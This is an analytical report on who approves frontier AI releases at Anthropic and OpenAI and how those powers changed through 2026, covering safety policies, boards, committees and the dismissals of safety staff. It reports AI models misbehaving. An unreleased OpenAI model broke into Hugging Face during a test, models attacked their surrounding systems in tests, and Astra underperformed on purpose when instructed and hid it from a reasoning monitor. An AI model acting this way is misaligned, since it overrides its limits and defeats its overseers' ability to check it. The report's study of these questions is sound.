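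Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what other developers did. It explained that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one company stopped while others continued with weak protections, Anthropic said, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

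The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its own plans still include some firm minimums. For instance, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes a commitment to keep at least ASL-3 protections on models that reach the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Many of the other plans are goals in a published roadmap, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them.

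Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross a threshold for automating AI research. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and delay until it can or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good protections, in which case Anthropic must match them.

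Both promises depend on knowing what happens inside other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell whether either promise applies. In the more likely case, where several companies are close together and some are careless, neither promise requires a delay. Version 3.1, from April 2026, adds that Anthropic remains free to pause in any circumstances.

The officer now approves Risk Reports, which replaced the Capability and Safeguards Reports. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. Version 3.0 called for "separate internal reviewers" to do this, but version 3.4 requires only that the company solicit comprehensive feedback. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and how to proceed with development and release. The report must explain why the benefits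 of Anthropic's models justify their risks. It must also discuss whether decisions since the last report to start using certain models internally still seem reasonable.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, illustrates what the officer now has to judge. It breaks the argument about misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Claude, Anthropic's own model, also reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review.

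An officer can compare a test score with a threshold and point to the result. But experts can disagree about whether something is "very unlikely", and an officer who finds the argument unconvincing has no fixed standard to cite against a chief executive who accepts it. In that sense, version 3 gave the officer and chief executive more joint discretion, but left the officer less protected when the two disagree.

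They can't always use this discretion alone. Even if Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry's models to be high, it may argue that its own models add little to the danger competitors create anyway. When that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. This check is sensible because every company in a race can make the same argument, and if all of them did, it would justify almost anything.

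The check depends on how Anthropic describes its own reasoning. No separate body decides whether the argument about rivals has played a major role, and the chief executive and the officer can make the decision on their own by concluding that the absolute risk is low.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust's part in releases

At first, the trust had the right to give its opinion on changes to the policy. Under version 2.2, it was also told of release decisions before they took effect. Under version 3.0, it was told only after the approval, but it gained the right to approve cases that rely on the risk posed by rivals. In April 2026, version 3.2 added regular briefings, the right to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers, and the right to request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report.

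The power to request a review matters because Anthropic otherwise has to commission one only when a report covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the company's conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each declare that a report leaves out too much. This is one of the few places in the current policy where the officer can clearly trigger something without the chief executive's agreement.

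Outside reviews could also give the trust better information than it gets from management. Aghion and Tirole identified reliance on management for information as a weakness of directors who see only the finished documents. But reviewers receive a report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so the trustees may have to decide before the review arrives. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing outside reviews first and says it may require this.

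Overall, the trust is stronger than it was in 2025, but it still has no written right to stop an ordinary release. If the trustees disagreed with a release that the chief executive and the officer had approved, they could request a review and state their views, or use their influence over who sits on the board.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

*Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 19 November 2026), a Swedish news item, summarised a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, the threshold for automated AI research, shortly before its stock market flotation.

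There are two ways to meet that threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and the trend seems likely to speed up further. Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' normal progress in one year. For example, if models' effective scale (computing power combined with better algorithms) normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in that time.

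In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) traced the change through Anthropic's filings with the US securities regulator. In an earlier amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts both expected and observed progress.

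Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages, so investors who read the amended prospectus got the news before most other people. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

The finding commits Anthropic to a good deal of work but not to a pause. The company plans to do ambitious security research and systematically check its models for misalignment. It plans to keep comprehensive records of critical AI development and have AI systems search them for signs of trouble. It also plans to make its own staff better at breaking its safeguards than all the outside participants in its reward programmes combined.

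Version 2.2 would have been stricter. Its threshold was also based on a doubling of progress, but it measured computing power and efficiency, while the newer one measures abilities. A model that reached it would have needed at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop theft by state-level attackers. Version 3.4 includes security of roughly that strength only in its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Under version 2.2, the officer could have refused to proceed until that security was in place. The current officer can still demand it, but has to persuade the chief executive that it is worth the delay.

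It isn't clear which other duties the finding triggers. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold, and the company based that conclusion on models it hasn't built yet. If one of them is imminent and no competitor is close behind, Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads the field would apply. Zinner says the company is still evaluating the implications. The officer's written duties include interpreting the policy, so these questions should be among the most important that anyone in the post has had to answer.

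### The dispute over version 3

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in a personal capacity on the day it came out. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he expected some people to be upset at the move away from hard commitments. He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought the policy was more binding than that.

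A critic commenting under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic's own staff had created this impression. In almost every conversation, the critic wrote, employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The critic made an exception for Karnofsky, saying his comments had been consistent, but another commenter disputed this, citing his earlier writing in favour of "if-then commitments".

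Karnofsky has a point about the policy's text. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. If it did so, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. When it published version 3.0, Anthropic gave up the unconditional promise because it expected to need the exception. But it wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others go ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen".

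Dropping the promise may still have been the more honest course. A promise that a company will probably break under pressure offers little assurance, and dropping it in advance at least tells people what to expect. But even a doubtful promise was useful to the officer, because breaking it in public would have embarrassed Anthropic, and the officer could have pointed to that risk in any argument with the chief executive. The officer lost this advantage because of what competitors might do, regardless of how well the officer had done the job.

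Criticism of Anthropic intensified on 18 November 2026, the day before the flotation, when the non-profit Center for AI Safety led a public statement about the risks the company was taking. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, more than 1,000 people have signed it, including winners of the Nobel Prize, Turing Award and Fields Medal. Techkoll reported that Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, which also criticises the AI companies, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning in public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that AI that builds itself was the company's competitive advantage.

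Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his side in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer through a "Race to the Top": it attracts staff and customers by showing that responsible practices are possible, and competitors then copy those practices. He wrote that when he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which practice had made them choose Anthropic, those companies almost always became more interested in that practice. He conceded that this approach works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. He rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wanted the industry to slow down.

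Amodei's argument is a reply to the charge that Anthropic makes the world more dangerous by competing, although his evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring. The argument doesn't cover the company's loss of a binding internal rule. If responsible practices attract staff and customers, Anthropic has a commercial reason to be careful, but that reason will be weakest when caution is most expensive for the business.

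In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company had used the freedom to pause set out in version 3.1, and it can resume releases on the same terms.

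## Who approves releases at OpenAI, and how has that changed?

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to release a model. That has been the written rule since December 2023. At first, only the full board could reverse a release decision. Since then, a board committee has gained the power to hold up releases, and two US states have made the committee's oversight part of formal agreements with the company. Meanwhile, the staff group that advises the chief executive has lost some of its ties to the board.

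### The board shared with Microsoft

The first body responsible for approving OpenAI's releases was the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, its largest investor. The board was supposed to review new models for serious risks before release. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from journalists and former insiders.

In June 2024, Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the joint board's approval, apparently using an unreleased version of GPT-4. Microsoft at first disputed this. The journalist Keach Hagey also described the test in *The Optimist* (2025), a book about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Hagey, nobody told OpenAI's directors that Microsoft had skipped the approval, and they found out when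 an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

Hagey reported two more episodes. Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but when the director Helen Toner asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one. Later, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of the model, didn't need the joint board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he hadn't told Altman that. The independent directors received this exchange in a file of evidence against Altman shortly before they dismissed him in November 2023, though he returned within days.

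These accounts come largely from people who had fallen out with Altman or the company, so they deserve some caution. But they agree on a weakness that would exist even if everyone had been honest. The joint board's approval was formally required, but apparently nobody checked for it before a test or launch went ahead. OpenAI's directors could intervene, but they relied on management to tell them when there was a reason to.

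### An advisory group under a board that can overrule

A month after Altman's return, OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, marked as a beta. It set out a chain of decision:

1. The preparedness team, whose later troubles belong to the history of OpenAI's safety staff, tested models and sent a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board.
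2. The advisory group assessed each case, and its chair sent leadership a recommendation with reasons, copying in the board.
3. Leadership made the decision.
4. The board could review the decision, reverse it or order a different course.

The framework also limited what leadership could decide. OpenAI scored each model from low to critical, both with and without protections, in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. With protections in place, a model had to score medium or below to be released and high or below to be developed further.

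The most useful provision for the board was probably OpenAI's promise that directors would receive the relevant documents "without needing to proactively ask", a sensible fix after the episodes with the joint board. Still, OpenAI didn't require leadership to wait for the board before releasing a model. A director who objected had to read the documents and persuade a majority of the board before launch, or else ask the company to withdraw a product that people were already using.

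### What changed in April 2025

OpenAI rewrote the framework sixteen months later. The chief executive still decides and the board can still reverse the decision, but much else in the framework has changed.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the advisory group | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| What directors receive | Monthly reports, copies of recommendations, and documents without having to ask | "Visibility into processes", plus any reports the Safety and Security Committee requests |
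| Condition for release | A score of medium or below with protections in place | For models at the High level, protections that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors review the evaluations, at intervals the advisory group sets or when leadership or the board asks | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available |
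| Emergency drills | At least yearly, as a recommended minimum | A lower priority than continuous testing |

The most important change is the new condition for release. OpenAI explained that it had been a mistake to judge protections by rerunning the same capability tests on the protected model. This is a fair point, because a model that refuses every test question gets a low score even if a determined user can get around its refusals in ten minutes. The company now asks how someone could cause the harm, which protections would prevent it, and how well each one works.

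The advisory group judges whether the protections are sufficient, and leadership can disagree. The drawback is that there is no longer a fixed score to settle the matter. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer ended up in much the same position ten months later.

OpenAI has also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous abilities but weaker protections. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

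Some changes made the framework stricter. The advisory group gained some minor decision-making power: it now has the final say on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework, and it approves the company's descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm. The highest danger level for cyberattacks also became easier to reach. In 2023 a model had to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which perhaps no system will ever do. In 2025 the wording became "many hardened real-world critical systems", a change that turned out to matter sixteen months later.

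In May 2026, OpenAI published a third document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It defers to the Preparedness Framework for decisions on releases, so it adds no new approver. It does give the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of the most serious risks for European purposes. OpenAI also committed to publishing material changes to the document, with its reasons, within 30 days.

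### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee, the body with the strongest claim to independence, could at first only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May 2024, as the company was starting to train its next major model. The committee's first job was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes.

Altman was one of four board directors on the committee, along with Bret Taylor, who chaired both the committee and the board, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Five employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security, so Altman and his employees held six of the nine original seats. Fortune (2024) observed at the time that Altman's membership could attract scrutiny. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. Later that summer, while Altman was still a member, OpenAI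 announced that Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was joining the board and the committee.

At the end of its review, the committee recommended strengthening its own role. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (16 September 2024) that the committee would become an independent body of the board, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Altman, Taylor and the employee members were no longer on it.

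The committee's powers also grew. "Along with the full board", it would oversee model launches and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Besides the briefings from company leadership, it would receive regular reports on current and future models and on what happened after launch. It would also meet regularly with representatives of the safety and security teams. These meetings may matter more than they seem to, because they give the committee a source of information other than management.

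OpenAI gave one example of the committee's work, which involved o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering. The committee had reviewed the criteria OpenAI used to decide whether o1 was fit for launch, along with the results of the safety evaluations. OpenAI didn't say whether the committee had asked for any changes.

In September 2024, OpenAI said it would build a single safety and security framework with clear criteria for launches, and that the committee would approve it. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the advisory group reviews proposed changes and leadership decides on them, as with any other recommendation. Material changes to the 2026 legal framework go to the committee "for oversight". The committee may well approve these documents in practice, but neither one requires its consent. Because the committee can delay a release but can't control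 the criteria for releases, it has to make its case again for every model.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025, after about a year of review, the attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, allowed it to restructure. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board, so its authority comes from the Foundation rather than from the management it oversees.

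*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), an Associated Press interview with Kolter, reports that the committee's role was a key part of the agreements. Their central promise is that decisions about safety and security come before financial considerations. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board, not the company's, but he may attend all the company's board meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety. Apart from Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, he is the only person named in the California memorandum.

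The documents differ on how much the committee can do without the rest of the board:

- In September 2024, OpenAI described the power to delay a release as one the committee had together with the full board.
- In the April 2025 framework, it gave the committee the right to review decisions and demand reports, and kept the power to reverse a decision for the board.
- The California memorandum goes furthest. It lets the committee itself require protective measures, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.

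Kolter played down the difference, telling O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed that the committee would keep the authority it already had. He described that authority as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", which is weaker than the power to halt a release. He may have been speaking loosely, but the chair's understanding of these powers matters because the committee probably won't try to halt a release if it thinks it can only request a delay.

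As worded, the memorandum lets the committee block releases, which puts it near the top of the scale of influence. The Foundation's board presumably still chooses the committee's members, so a majority of the board could get its way by replacing them. But two attorneys general would be watching, which makes this a much less appealing option than changing a company policy.

The committee gained this position without first building a record of good advice, at least not a public one. Its two biggest gains in authority came after a crisis over Altman's candour with the board and after a review by state officials whose consent OpenAI needed. The models of repeated delegation barely cover cases where a principal hands over authority because a third party insists on it.

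### The release of Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had written its strictest rules for this situation. A few weeks earlier, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

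In this case, the April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified protections and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework describes suitable controls only for the High level, one step below Critical. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level.

OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet new, stricter security requirements. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, also reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI called for a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)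 noted that most of that framework dated back to 2023.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and, in the same post, judged its protections sufficient for release. It used the April 2025 definition of Critical, so the model seems to have arrived before the promised update. Astra went on general release on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning, but only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

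On a strict reading of the framework, OpenAI arguably should have stopped all work to make Astra more capable until it had published a Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that it set stricter controls at once and stopped whatever failed to meet them, and that this served the same purpose. But the company was working out the standard while the model that had to meet it was awaiting release, which made it harder to be strict.

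The judgement was not easy. In Astra's favour, OpenAI reported that it refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task, Sol did so 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

However, Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Researchers told both models to deliberately do badly on a quiz about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a monitor reading the models' written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's cases but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert underperformance by Astra. The model did this only when researchers told it to evade detection, but the finding weakens any assurance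 based on low test scores, such as the conclusion that Astra falls short of the High level for speeding up AI research. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish the model's reliability in other settings.

Neither OpenAI's post of 1 September nor its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, names the body that approved Astra, the first model OpenAI has rated Critical. The post says only that "we believe" the protections are sufficient. Under the framework, the advisory group would have made a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate would have decided, and the Safety and Security Committee could have stepped in. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that draws on TechCrunch, states that the committee has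 the final say on releases such as Astra, but there is no public record of the committee using that power to clear this model. It may have examined Astra for weeks and been satisfied, or it may have received a briefing and raised no objection.

### How independent is the committee?

Six days after Astra's release, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the standard method of training models from human feedback, and founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the Foundation and the company, but according to the Foundation's announcement, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

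Christiano is a surprising choice for a company that wants a quiet committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", wasn't on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. He can also read a model's test results himself, which is the ability the committee most needs to check management's account of the model.

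The appointment also takes one of the US government's most experienced people off the work he knows best. Christiano remains a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests frontier models, but to avoid a conflict of interest he will stay out of everything there that concerns OpenAI and out of all model evaluations.

The longer-standing worry about independence is that the boards overlap. When the agreements were signed, the three members other than Kolter also sat on the board of the company whose releases they might have to stop. A company director sees the sales forecasts, knows what a month's delay would cost, and has to keep working with the executives afterwards. The promise to put safety before money applies to these directors too, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a director has kept it.

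OpenAI defends the arrangement on the grounds that the committee belongs to the Foundation, which controls the company, and that its oversight covers all of OpenAI. The Foundation adds that the attorneys general helped strengthen the structure over a year of review, and that governance is better with people who are "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". A practical argument for some overlap is that directors who attend the company's meetings hear about a planned release early, when it is easier to change, whereas a committee made up entirely of outsiders could well hear about it last. Kolter and Christiano can sit in on the company's board meetings but have no vote, which gives them much of that benefit with less of a conflict of interest.

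OpenAI does fairly well on independent oversight of safety decisions by industry standards. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most developers have no mechanism for such oversight.

The committee's staff may matter as much as its members. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy non-profit Encode and one of OpenAI's sharper critics, told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire its own staff. Employees who reported to the committee and could run or repeat tests would probably help it more than another clause in an agreement.

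The committee's proceedings are confidential, and Kolter cited this when he declined to tell O'Brien whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Some secrecy is easy to defend because the committee discusses unreleased products and security holes that attackers could exploit, and its members probably speak more freely in private. But OpenAI could say after a launch that the committee had reviewed a model and whether it had set conditions, without revealing any of those discussions. Christiano, who has joined the committee, wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but nobody outside the company can currently judge the committee that way.

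## What has happened to the staff who do the safety assessments?

OpenAI has closed three safety teams since 2024 and reorganised a fourth so heavily that the Financial Times reported its end. In October 2026 it also dismissed three safety researchers. Nobody outside the company can tell whether its tests have become worse as a result. But its oversight bodies rely on safety staff for evidence, and the dismissals gave those who remain a reason to be careful about what they say.

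The directors on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee don't test models themselves, so they can stop a dangerous release only if an employee finds the danger and someone tells them about it. If, for example, staff find the problem in 70 per cent of dangerous models and report 90 per cent of what they find, the committee hears about 63 per cent of the dangerous models (0.7 × 0.9). If staff become afraid and report only half of what they find, the figure falls to 35 per cent, even though their skills and the committee's powers haven't changed. The committee might not notice, because it would also hear nothing if staff had found no problems.

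### The teams that closed

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left within hours of each other, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fung reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after employee revolt* that Leike said the company had underinvested in safety and that tensions with its leadership had "reached a breaking point".

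Leike also wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never got close to the promised 20 per cent and that management repeatedly turned down its requests. No public figures show how much it received. The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, which would have been a shrinking share of a fast-growing total. In *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, thanked Leike and defended the company's record, including its early work on assessing AI systems for catastrophic risks.

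The AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. It closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, Brundage said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish. Two months earlier, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had described the same problem to Fortune (2024). He said there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on AGI risks, and that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate.

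Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* adds a third closure, that of the Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

None of these three teams had the job of assessing models before release, so their closure is only indirect evidence about the assessments. The preparedness team had that job, and it lost its first head, Aleksander Mądry, when OpenAI moved him to other work in 2024. An unnamed former senior employee later said he had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

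### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported on 11 July 2026 that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, was leaving and that the company was putting its safety and research teams under a single new vice-president.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI called this streamlining ahead of a planned stock market flotation.

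OpenAI then told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its new head of safety. The Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report.

As Constantin pointed out, nobody disputes that OpenAI divided the work among senior staff by subject. The two accounts differ on whether what remains is still a team, which matters because some dangers affect more than one subject. For instance, if a model deliberately does badly on tests, its biological and cyber results are equally unreliable. By OpenAI's account, Jain can combine the results, but Constantin concluded that no single team now has a complete view.

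Ordinary reorganisation is a plausible explanation. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* stressed that the change came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. But the merger of safety and research was already in the news on 11 July, apparently before that disclosure, so the incident probably didn't cause it. Safety specialists who work alongside researchers may also hear of problems early enough to fix them easily. And OpenAI's two-week training pause that summer suggests that safety concerns could still slow the company down, at least after a public embarrassment.

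The merger still has a drawback. A serious disagreement between separate safety and research departments is likely to reach the chief executive, but a vice-president who runs both can settle one privately, and may also be the person under most pressure to finish the next model.

Staff turnover is also hard to interpret. Tech Brew (2026), discussing a series of exits from AI companies in February, accepted that turnover at big technology firms is normal but argued that so many prominent departures in a short time pointed to a deeper ethical problem. A list of departures can't show that by itself, because larger companies lose more people every year and OpenAI has grown quickly. A fair comparison would need the number of safety staff who joined or stayed, which isn't public.

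### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In the first days of coverage, Kanchwala reported that the accusations included sharing material with an outside AI safety organisation (2026, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*).

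A week later the three published a letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a third oversight body, the Mission Advisory Council. The letter and their posts on X give their side:

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason for the dismissal, by the researcher's account | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
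| Korbak | Technical contact for METR in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident | OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was the way he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they stood |
| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough | OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
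| Balesni | Negotiated with other companies on keeping models possible to monitor | He believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety before OpenAI's short-term interests | Board members and senior executives knew of the work; he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

They also denied leaking information about Astra's design to The Information, a technology news site. They wrote that the resulting article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

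OpenAI responded the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details.

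The two sides agree that Wang opened a sensitive email and that Korbak and Balesni shared information with outsiders as part of their work. They dispute whether any of this broke the rules. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say the company was still working them out during an unprecedented investigation. OpenAI may have good reasons not to discuss individual employees in public, but it could publish the rules that applied in September so that readers could judge how clear they were.

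Korbak's account and OpenAI's denial could also both be true, because a company can object to how an employee talked to an evaluator without objecting to the conversation itself. But if the remaining staff don't know which ways of talking to evaluators are acceptable, it is sensible for them to tell outsiders less, even if all three dismissals were justified.

OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises Aschenbrenner's version, in which he sent the board a memo about poor security and OpenAI then looked for a reason to fire him. Another disputed dismissal became public in February 2026. OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow AI erotica, according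 to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false".

Each time, the company gave the employee's conduct as the reason. Balesni and Aschenbrenner said the reason was their dissent, and the executive denied the accusation against her. These cases are weaker evidence of retaliation than they seem, because an employer that wanted to punish dissent would look for a breach of conduct rules, and an employee who had broken those rules would have reason to blame dissent. An independent investigation could determine which had happened, but there is no public sign of one in any of these cases.

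The three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for restricting METR. They also asked for no further developments that make models harder to monitor, and for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

The people who made the request about monitoring knew the problem well. Korbak had helped investigate why Astra-class models are harder to monitor through their written reasoning, a weakness OpenAI disclosed in Astra's system card. His dismissal removed one of the people best able to tell the committee how serious that weakness was.

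There is no public record of a reply from any of the three bodies. The advisory group was in an awkward position, because its members work for the leadership that had just dismissed the people who wrote the letter. The committee had more freedom, and since September its members have included Paul Christiano, who could judge the technical claims. It may have asked questions in private. But even a short public statement that staff may bring safety concerns directly to the committee would have given employees information that OpenAI's statement left out.

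### What staff can still say

Before the dismissals, AI company employees spoke quite freely about policy. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues say 394 of the signatories, roughly a third, were from OpenAI. They credit Wang with coining "pacing" in this sense.

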